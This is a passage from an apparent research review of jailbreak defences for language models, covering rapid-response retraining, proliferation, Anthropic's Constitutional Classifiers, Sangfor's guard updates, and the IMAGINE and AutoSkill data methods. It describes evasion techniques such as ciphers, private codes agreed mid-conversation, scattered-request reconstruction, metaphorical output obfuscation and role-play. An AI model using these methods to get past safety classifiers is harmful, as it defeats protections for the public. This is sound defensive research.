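These percentages are relative to the success rate before retraining. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts with the known versions and 1,000 with the changed ones, and half of each succeed against the original system. After retraining, about 2 attempts with the known versions would still succeed, compared with 32 with the changed versions. The changed versions would succeed 16 times as often, even though both reductions sound nearly complete.

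Most of the benefit depended on proliferation. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard without any generated jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time over both kinds of test. With the maximum of 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The researchers kept the training set the same size by repeating the observed examples, so the improvement came from the variety of the generated prompts, not from longer training.

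The generator's quality mattered less. Rapid Response tested generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and replacing the weakest with the strongest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%. The improvement was uneven, and the other defences gained little from a stronger generator.

All these results come from attacks that Peng and colleagues generated in advance, so no attacker could adapt to the retrained guard. The model trained with Rainbow Teaming did far worse against a fresh search than against a fixed set of prompts, so these averages may be too favourable.

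### The change from Caesar to Morse

The Morse test is the most relevant to changed encodings, but the headline average gives little information about it. Peng and colleagues show the results for each strategy only in an appendix chart, and they don't give a number for Morse code or discuss it separately.

Even with an average reduction of 93.6%, one of the six changed versions could still succeed fairly often. If each version succeeded in 50 out of 100 attempts before retraining, there would be 300 successes in total, and about 19 would remain afterwards. If all 19 were in Morse code, the Morse code version's success rate would have fallen only from 50% to 19%, while the other five fell to zero.

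If Morse code worked less often before retraining, the same average reduction could occur without retraining blocking any of it. Suppose Morse code succeeded in 15 attempts and each of the other versions in 50, for a total of 265 successes. A 93.6% reduction would leave about 17, which could include all 15 from Morse code. A low starting rate is plausible because two of the three chatbots were small models that may have had trouble reading Morse code.

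A good result would also be hard to interpret, because the guard could achieve it by learning to block anything that looks like a cipher, without being able to read it. The harmless prompts in training came from ordinary chats, which seldom contain ciphers, while the harmful ones included about a thousand attempts at writing in a cipher. Peng and colleagues also used ordinary chats, from WildChat, to measure refusals of harmless prompts, so their test would hardly detect this kind of over-refusal. Harmless questions in Morse code would have let them calculate the harm gap and find out whether the guard blocks Morse code regardless of content.

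The changed version of Crescendo raises a similar problem. Encoding the user's messages in Base64 conceals their wording, but the conversation still has several turns, and the guard was trained on many harmful conversations with that structure. It could therefore block the conversation because of its structure, without interpreting the encoded text.

### When a quick repair is good enough

Peng and colleagues do not claim that rapid response is enough for every danger. The developer has to learn of a new jailbreak before people do much harm with it. Monitoring and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, can help. Both work better if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. The developer must then train, test and release a new guard quickly.

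The approach also depends on failures being low-stakes, meaning that no single harmful answer does great damage. If one answer can cause a disaster, blocking the next one comes too late. The approach is more likely to work when an attacker needs help over a long period, or when people first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, because the developer then has time to notice.

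RapidResponseBench does not test these conditions, because it gives the defence a few successful attacks. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defence retrains itself may design attacks to exploit the process.

### Anthropic's use of proliferation

Anthropic adopted the idea when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists proliferation as one way to strengthen the model's guards within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak. At launch, these guards covered only information relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that proliferation helps less against attacks that differ from those already observed.

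Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break earlier versions of its guards, called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts in half by date, generated variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The jailbreak success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

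This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in that people wrote the later attacks and the split follows the order in which they arrived. But those attacks may largely reuse earlier techniques, and Anthropic doesn't report a separate rate for techniques that first appeared in the second half. The attackers were also targeting the old guards, so they could not adapt to the new one.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. Retraining also increased the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic expected more harmless examples from advanced biology to reduce these false alarms.

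To find jailbreaks, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $26,000, ran slower and more powerful classifiers on past conversations, and paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. It assumed that someone developing a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that a jailbreak that worked for only a day or two would therefore be of limited use. It forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

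Anthropic later repaired a released model's safeguards, though it may not have used proliferation. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government restricted access to the model on June 12. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for how often it blocked changed versions of the technique.

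OpenAI uses the term "rapid response loop" for a method that relies more on search. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) concerns malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails and web pages. OpenAI trained an attacker model to look for new attacks of this kind, then retrained the agent to ignore those that worked. OpenAI can also add outsiders' attacks to the loop. Unlike proliferation, this process can begin before anyone outside the company has used the attack.

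### A similar loop in daily use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of repeated repairs. It describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has updated its guard classifier since April 2026. The system needs at least 30 examples of a new threat, and staff must confirm the threat before retraining starts. This check makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the guard by planting misleading examples.

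For a new disguise, a language model turns the examples into a set of rewriting rules. The system applies these rules to both harmful and harmless requests to produce roughly 4,000 new training examples, about half of them harmless. The current guard then classifies each example several times. The system keeps every example that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. It then trains a new guard from the original base model on these examples and all the data kept from earlier rounds. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's older manual process.

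The harmless examples made a large difference for role-play. The original guard blocked 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also 66.9% of harmless ones, so the harm gap was about 31 points. After the role-play round, the guard blocked 97.7% of the harmful prompts and only 1.7% of the harmless ones, which raised the gap to 96 points.

Sangfor's results also show that training a guard on some threats may help little with the next one. Ming and colleagues score their guards with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a guard misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts. On requests rewritten in mathematical symbols, the original guard scored 58.0. Five rounds of training on other threats, including role-play and classical Chinese, raised this only to 68.7. One round on the symbols themselves raised it to 97.0. That last round also raised the score on LogicBreak, a separate published attack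 of the same kind, from 77.3 to 92.4. The gain on LogicBreak is good evidence that the training transfers to another variant, and it supports updating a guard when a new encoding appears.

Automatic systems are still weak at detection. Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats. It retrains only when incoming prompts look unusual, and it never reacted to two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language. Sangfor relies partly on customers and its own security staff to report such failures.

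Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them to staff. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the system failed on twice because the models that generate its training examples were weak in that language. Proliferation has the same limitation with ciphers, since a generator that writes a cipher badly cannot supply good examples for training the guard.

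## Constitutional Classifiers: filters trained on transformed requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on data generated from written rules, so unlike proliferation, the method does not need an observed attack to start from. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write requests and answers that fit the rules, disguised many of them automatically, and trained two guard classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears, so the second can catch a harmful answer even when the first failed to detect the harmful request.

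In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues had also fine-tuned a model on successful attacks, but the training did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

Constitutional Classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of requests in a dangerous field. An amateur trying to make a chemical weapon could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful to them than one that works nearly every time.

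### From rules to training data

The rules form what Anthropic calls a constitution, a plain-English list of forbidden and allowed content. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing or spreading the most dangerous chemicals covered by the international treaty. The much longer list of allowed content includes school chemistry, common medicines and gardening tips, but also crimes such as making a fake ID. Forgery counts as harmless here only because this classifier deals solely with chemical weapons.

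A model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals.

The program then changes the form of each text but keeps its meaning, so the label "harmful" or "harmless" should still be correct. The transformations include translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and rewriting in the style of known jailbreaks. The program also combines them, so a question about dodging tram fares might be turned into a role-play scene and then translated into Kiswahili. Sharma and colleagues withhold some details for security reasons, and it is unclear which ciphers, if any, they used in training.

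The prototype's training data also included attacks from automated red teaming. A model received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlined a new attack, often one spanning several turns, and then filled in the outline. Many of the attacks that appeared to succeed had drawn an answer to a different question, and training on these made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the answer overlapped enough with an unguarded model's answer to the undisguised question. They balanced these attacks with about as many harmless questions on the same topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data.

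### Reading the answer as well as the request

Suppose a user asks in Morse code how to get into a cinema without paying, and the model answers in plain English. An input classifier that wasn't trained on Morse code may let the request through. The output classifier's task is the same as usual, because the answer looks like any other answer about dodging tickets. It needs no training on the encoding as long as only the request is encoded.

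An attacker can respond by asking for the answer in code too. A capable classifier can often read a standard code such as Base64, but a private code agreed in the conversation is harder to deal with. For example, the user might call the cinema "the library" and the ticket "a bookmark". The answer then looks like advice about libraries, and only a reader who has seen the user's message can tell what it means.

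Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block messages that try to set up a code, or that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who had not seen the request. Its instructions are to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any conversation too obscure to follow. The classifier doesn't have to decode anything, but it also no longer separates harmful from harmless requests. A novelist who wants to practise an invented language with the model would trigger the rule. If the rule works as intended, the refusal rate in such conversations is high for harmful and harmless requests alike, so the harm gap is close to zero.

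The output classifier has to decide while the answer is still appearing. It is a language model with one extra output, a score after each token (a word or part of a word) that estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. For an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, training minimises

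L = λ·L_NTP + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), with k running from 1 to T

pₖ is the estimate after k tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. For a harmful answer it equals −ln pₖ, so estimates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of about 2.3, 0.7 and 0.1. Because the sum covers every position, the total penalty is lower when the classifier recognises a harmful answer early. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It discourages overfitting to the safety data, and λ sets its weight.

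The estimate pₖ changes its meaning during training. If sₖ is the score at position k, then

pₖ = (1 − ω)·sₖ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω rises from 0, where each position's score counts by itself, to 1, where only the highest score so far counts. It reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Training on the highest score matches how the system works in use, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Using only the highest score from the start would make training unstable, since the classifier would learn only from the highest-scoring token.

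Some harmful text can still appear before the system stops the answer. In a test on about 10,000 answers, a later version blocked 96.7% of the attacks, but in 1.17% of all attempts it acted only after the user would have seen something harmful.

### The prototype against 405 invited attackers

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Each had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

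Nobody succeeded. A judge compared the reports with an unguarded model's answers and found none that answered all ten questions in even half as much detail. When the judge required similar detail, the best report answered five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed at first because a programming error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

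The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Being this strict gave it a large advantage against attackers, but Anthropic could not have released it.

The participants tried encodings, role-play and gradual escalation. The most successful methods were rewording the question until it sounded harmless and getting very long answers that happened to contain the terms the judge checked for. Sharma and colleagues argue that many of these answers had little practical use, and that the participants had mostly exploited the judge.

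The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different systems. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the safety-trained model to about 14%. The first figure is low, probably because the participants had often changed the question itself. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

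### The later version and its held-out attacks

To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues extended the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, and used more data and more transformations. They left out the automated red teaming because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden content that they blurred the distinction between the two. The new classifiers were based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons.

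Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. The refusal rate in 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes as not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Some of the test attacks used transformations that were also in the training data, so Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 attempts that used only techniques and transformations absent from it. Some of these were entirely new jailbreaks, and others targeted classifiers specifically. At least some of this set probably reaches the third level, a new family of attack.

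They describe the 95% as a result on held-out attacks, but Anthropic's summary reports 10,000 test prompts, so the figure probably also covers attacks with familiar transformations. The summary gives a success rate of 4.4%, or 440 prompts. If the 5,681 attempts were among the 10,000, their success rate was under 8% even if they accounted for every success.

Another strength of the test is that Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from an unguarded model, so blocking garbled requests that no model could follow doesn't improve the classifiers' results. But they chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in what appears to be the same dataset, which would make the result look somewhat better than it is. They also don't report a separate rate for ciphers.

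Over-refusal was more noticeable in chemistry than overall. In chats about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% of requests and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. None of these tests was designed to include harmless requests written in cipher, so the effect of the rule against ciphers on over-refusal remains unknown.

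### What more data and more transformations added

Sharma and colleagues trained further classifiers to find out what the protection depended on. They compared how many attacks each caught when all blocked harmless requests at the same rate. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. Adding more kinds of transformation generally helped too, although they tested this with only a quarter of the training text.

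Larger input classifiers also caught more attacks, and their performance dropped less when the attacks were unfamiliar. This fits the argument by Wei and colleagues that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects. The larger classifiers also raised fewer false alarms on difficult chemistry questions, which suggests that the smaller ones blocked some of these questions because they did not understand them.

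The output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a disguise that is new to the input classifier can still draw a familiar kind of answer. The other is that the held-out attacks confused the guarded model more often, and its clumsy answers may have looked suspicious. The researchers did not separate the two effects. If the first is the main one, the result supports checking answers as a general defence against new encodings. The second would help less against an attacker whose code the model handles well.

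The allowed half of the constitution was important for stopping attacks. Without the harmless examples written from it, robustness fell by more than 40%, even though the training data still contained ordinary harmless requests. A classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking it, and more attacks then score below the threshold. WildTeaming's harmless examples had a similar benefit.

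### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts over an estimated 3,700 hours. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

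The most successful strategies included role-play, replacing sensitive words with harmless ones, and using ciphers and encodings to hide the answer from the output classifier. The rule against setting up codes had therefore not prevented attackers from using them. The challenge did favour attackers, who learned at once from an automatic judge whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone following dangerous instructions at home could not find this out so easily. Attackers also benefited because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have retrained them after the first success.

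### Constitutional Classifiers++

The next version responded to two kinds of attack that Anthropic found in further tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In reconstruction, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material, and the model puts them together. In output obfuscation, the model answers in metaphors, riddles or substitute words. Both exploit the separation between the two classifiers, since the output classifier never sees the request.

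These attacks also make the model less capable, so the attacker gets worse answers. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The difference between the two scores suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. For the conversation about libraries and bookmarks, its input would include both the agreement on the code and the coded answer. The existing input classifier worked well when they let it continue reading into the answer, so they did not need a new training method. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now checked every answer.

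They reduced the added computation in two steps. The first was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm only leads to a second check.

The second step replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. After token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

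σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where ψₜ contains the model's internal activations from all its layers, W and b are learned weights, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. This takes very little extra computation.

Training such a probe raises a problem that the earlier loss did not fully solve. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. If every token counts equally, training pushes the estimate for that shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and then weight each position by

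wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions where the probe is confident of harm dominate the loss, and a low score on the harmless opening costs almost nothing. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs a great deal, as it should when one alarm stops the answer. The averaging keeps a single odd token from raising the alarm.

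In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

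| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Cost compared with the old pair | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

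The evidence on robustness is weaker than the ranking suggests. The final system had one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. The same number of attempts would have produced about four at the old pair's rate and one or two at the cascade's, so the result does not show that the final system is safer than the cascade. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during testing.

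Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Paid participants attacking the cascade also found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Failure to find one in such a contest is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

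How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new system's rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38 percentage points in 2025. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original pair of filters had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

Another test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, none of which were in the training data. The best probe, without a second classifier, let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Its training data came from the rules and the machine-made transformations, so the result is good evidence that such data can protect against disguises that people invent. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how the probe did on encodings alone.

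### Changing the rules after release

Because the data comes from rules, a developer can change what a classifier blocks by rewriting the rules and generating new examples. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, whose classifier had been blocking too much legitimate biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic consulted experts, described harmless uses in more detail in the constitution, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and research requests that could serve good or bad ends.

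A developer can also change the classifier's threshold without changing its rules. In a 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests that the classifier blocks because they look too much like harmful ones. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more over-refusal to miss fewer attacks.

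## IMAGINE and AutoSkill: finding the gaps in a training set

A program that disguises harmful requests can produce far more examples than a developer needs, and many will resemble ones already in the training set. Anthropic used written rules to decide what its classifiers' training data should include. IMAGINE (2025) and AutoSkill (2026) instead use the numbers a language model computes when it reads a prompt, IMAGINE to write new examples and AutoSkill to choose among existing ones.

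### Prompts as points on a map

A language model passes a text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called internal activations, for every token. The last token's activations can serve as an embedding of the whole text because they depend on all the tokens before it. IMAGINE and AutoSkill both take these activations from an intermediate layer.

An embedding gives a text coordinates in a space with thousands of dimensions, where similar texts lie close together. The story of the penniless film critic would probably lie closer to one about a retired ticket inspector than to the same request in Kiswahili. If a training set has many stories but no translations, the area around the Kiswahili prompt is empty. An example from that area should teach the model more than another story would.

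### How IMAGINE writes new disguises

Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forewarned is Forearmed* that real jailbreaks and public safety data lie in different parts of such a map. They compared the two by reducing the embeddings to two dimensions and plotting them. Their method for filling the gap, IMAGINE, has two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to hide a harmful request inside a realistic scenario. They started with 600 seed pairs, each containing a plain request and a disguised version. People matched 300 by hand, and the researchers used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to produce the rest. The training also favoured scenarios that differed from those in the pairs.

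The second stage has six rounds. Each round starts from a fresh copy of the first-stage model and trains it to write disguises unlike those of earlier rounds. In round t, training minimises

L = 0.2·Σᵢ L_con(i) + 0.6·L_topic + 0.2·L_dis, with i running from 1 to t − 1

L_con(i) is the average squared distance among the new texts minus their average squared distance from the texts of round i. It is lowest when the new texts lie close together and far from the earlier ones, so each round's texts should fall in a different area.

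Distance alone would also favour nonsense. L_dis therefore pulls each new text towards plain harmful requests and away from harmless ones:

L_dis = ‖h − x‖² − ‖s − x‖²

Here x, h and s are the embeddings of the new text, a harmful request and a harmless request. L_topic compares the new text with the request it disguises, with a margin to discourage simply repeating it.

This formula pushes each round away from the previous ones, so IMAGINE spreads outwards from its seeds. The formula doesn't include real jailbreaks or aim at a measured gap. The evidence that IMAGINE filled the gap comes from plotting the results afterwards, which showed that the new texts lay closer to real jailbreaks than the public safety data did.

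Some texts also lost their harmful purpose over successive rounds. By the third round of one published example, a request for a hacking script had become a request for a tool to find and fix bugs. When Liu and colleagues tried IMAGINE's texts as attacks, the texts succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers present this as reassurance that the method is a poor attack tool, but it also means that the models already handled most of the new training prompts safely.

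### What IMAGINE's examples added

Liu and colleagues trained three models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. They used 3,000 examples from IMAGINE, either alone or added to 3,000 from a public safety dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF. For comparison, they tried adding 3,000 plain harmful requests that DeepSeek-V3 had only reworded.

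The table gives attack success rates in percent for two of the five attack methods tested. GPTFuzzer varies jailbreak templates written by people. ReNeLLM is the attack from RapidResponseBench that hides a request in unfinished material.

| Model | Attack | Before | IMAGINE alone | PKU alone | PKU and rewordings | PKU and IMAGINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GPTFuzzer | 100 | 90 | 90 | 92 | 0 |
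| Qwen2.5 7B | ReNeLLM | 100 | 92 | 100 | 86 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTFuzzer | 76 | 4 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReNeLLM | 100 | 78 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTFuzzer | 40 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ReNeLLM | 100 | 68 | 98 | 100 | 34 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both mixtures add the same amount of data. IMAGINE did much better than rewording in three of the six rows and about equally well in the other three. The largest difference was on Qwen2.5, where GPTFuzzer still succeeded 90% of the time after the model was trained on either dataset alone, but never after it was trained on both. Liu and colleagues do not explain this odd result. Every rate they report is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 attempts per test, so differences of a few points mean little.

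None of the five attack methods supplied training data, but three of them (GPTFuzzer, TAP and AutoDAN) mostly produce readable framings, as IMAGINE does, so they test new variants of known families. IMAGINE alone cut TAP's success rate from 48% to 8% on Qwen2.5 and to zero on both Llama models. Another of the five, GCG, belongs to a new family because it adds machine-optimised strings to the request. However, it succeeded at most 8% of the time before training, so there was little room for improvement.

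No test used a full cipher. ReNeLLM comes closest to an encoding, since it can misspell or partly translate a request before hiding it. IMAGINE, used alone, was also least effective against ReNeLLM.

General ability changed little in most cases. With PKU-SafeRLHF and IMAGINE together, the average MMLU score fell from 67.7% to 65.8% on Qwen2.5 and rose from 53.0% to 54.3% on Llama 3.1. The largest fall was to 63.5%, on Qwen2.5 with a different safety dataset. Llama 3.2 scored about 26% throughout, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score had little room to fall. Liu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal.

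### How AutoSkill chooses prompts

AutoSkill selects from jailbreaks that already exist. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, object to choosing training data by human labels such as "role-play" or "obfuscation", because a model may not organise prompts the way people do. They look for directions in the model's activations instead and use the same idea to choose mathematics examples.

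For the safety experiment, the researchers collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 published attacks, including ciphers, translations and pictures made of text characters. They gave each prompt to Mistral 7B, a model with weak safety training, and recorded its activations at the last token.

Kang and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. They kept 25 directions, which preserved 73% of the variation, so each prompt became a point z with 25 coordinates.

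To cover this space with few examples, the program repeatedly adds the prompt that is furthest from everything chosen so far. If S is the set of chosen prompts, the next one is

argmaxᵢ minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, with i outside S and j in S

Suppose there were only one direction, with the film critic at 0, the ticket inspector at 1, the Kiswahili prompt at 6 and a Morse code prompt at 10. The program starts with the critic, then picks Morse code, the farthest prompt. The Kiswahili prompt is now 4 away from its nearest chosen neighbour and the inspector only 1 away, so the program picks Kiswahili next. If it can pick only three prompts, it leaves out the inspector, whose story adds little to the critic's.

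### AutoSkill against random selection

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 50 to 100 jailbreaks, chosen either by AutoSkill or at random from the same pool. Every training set had two harmless examples for each harmful one. They tested the models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 2,000 from an earlier dataset whose prompts each combine two to five named tactics. The table shows how many prompts each model explicitly refused, as judged by GPT-4.1.

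| Jailbreaks in training | WildJailbreak, AutoSkill | WildJailbreak, random | Combined tactics, AutoSkill | Combined tactics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

AutoSkill did better than random selection in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 37 prompts out of 2,000. On WildJailbreak, 70 chosen examples did as well as 80 random ones, and 80 chosen did as well as 90 random, so careful selection was worth about ten extra examples. It was worth less on the combined tactics. This advantage matters little when a generator can write thousands more examples. Kang and colleagues report only one figure for random selection at each budget, so we can't tell how much a different random draw would have changed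 the result.

The refusal counts don't measure over-refusal. The harmless examples were all plain questions, so the model could have learned to refuse prompts because they were disguised. WildJailbreak includes disguised harmless prompts to prevent this. The fixed ratio makes the comparison with random selection fair but does not remove this problem.

The test prompts came from other collections, but their tactics, such as role-play and false authority, also appear in the training pool, so they mainly test new variants of those tactics. Some of the combined prompts contain encoded parts, including a sentence in a simple letter-shift cipher, but the pool also contained cipher attacks. Kang and colleagues do not report a separate result for encoded prompts or how many ciphers AutoSkill selected.

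They also found that prompts from different attack families had overlapping activations, and concluded that many apparently different jailbreaks are redundant. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, in which points can overlap even if other dimensions separate them.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, give a reason to doubt that the overlap holds for other models. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, leaving out one type of attack at a time. On the type left out, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, on which the probes transferred better. AutoSkill's safety experiment used only a Mistral model, though an older one.

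### Writing examples for missing features

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) combines AutoSkill's use of activations with IMAGINE's generation of new text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content.

The Qwen Team ran a sample of WildJailbreak through Qwen3-8B and listed the features that no example activated. A judge model picked out those relevant to safety. A generator then wrote plain and disguised prompts from a description of each missing feature, and the team kept only prompts that activated it. The resulting data covered 99.74% of the target features, but this figure means little by itself because selecting prompts this way almost guaranteed it.

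The team held the number of safety examples at 8,000, which makes the training results more informative. With WildJailbreak data alone, attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time and the model refused 34.5% of harmless prompts. Replacing half the data with examples for missing features gave rates of 24.0% and 20.5%, while replacing half with untargeted synthetic examples gave 20.0% and 36.0%.

If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the targeted examples raised the harm gap from 43.5 to 55.5 points, close to the 57.5 points from 120,000 WildJailbreak examples. All of this gain came from fewer refusals of harmless prompts, while attacks succeeded slightly more often. The test prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so the experiment does not show whether filling in features helps against a new family.

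### Gaps that the methods cannot find

A program can fill a gap on purpose only if something marks the place as empty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, make this explicit in a method for building training sets for tasks such as detecting toxic text. They compare a seed set with a larger "anchor" collection that represents the task, and define

missing features = features in the anchor set − features in the seed set

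Suppose the anchor set activates 100 relevant features and the seeds activate 60 of them. The program writes examples for the other 40 and reaches full coverage. If neither set contains Morse code, features specific to Morse code do not count as missing, so coverage is still 100%.

AutoSkill's pool of jailbreaks plays a similar role to the anchor set, since the program cannot select a disguise that isn't in the pool. IMAGINE can write new prompts, but its generator learned to disguise requests as prose scenarios, so pushing it away from its earlier texts is unlikely to make it invent a cipher.

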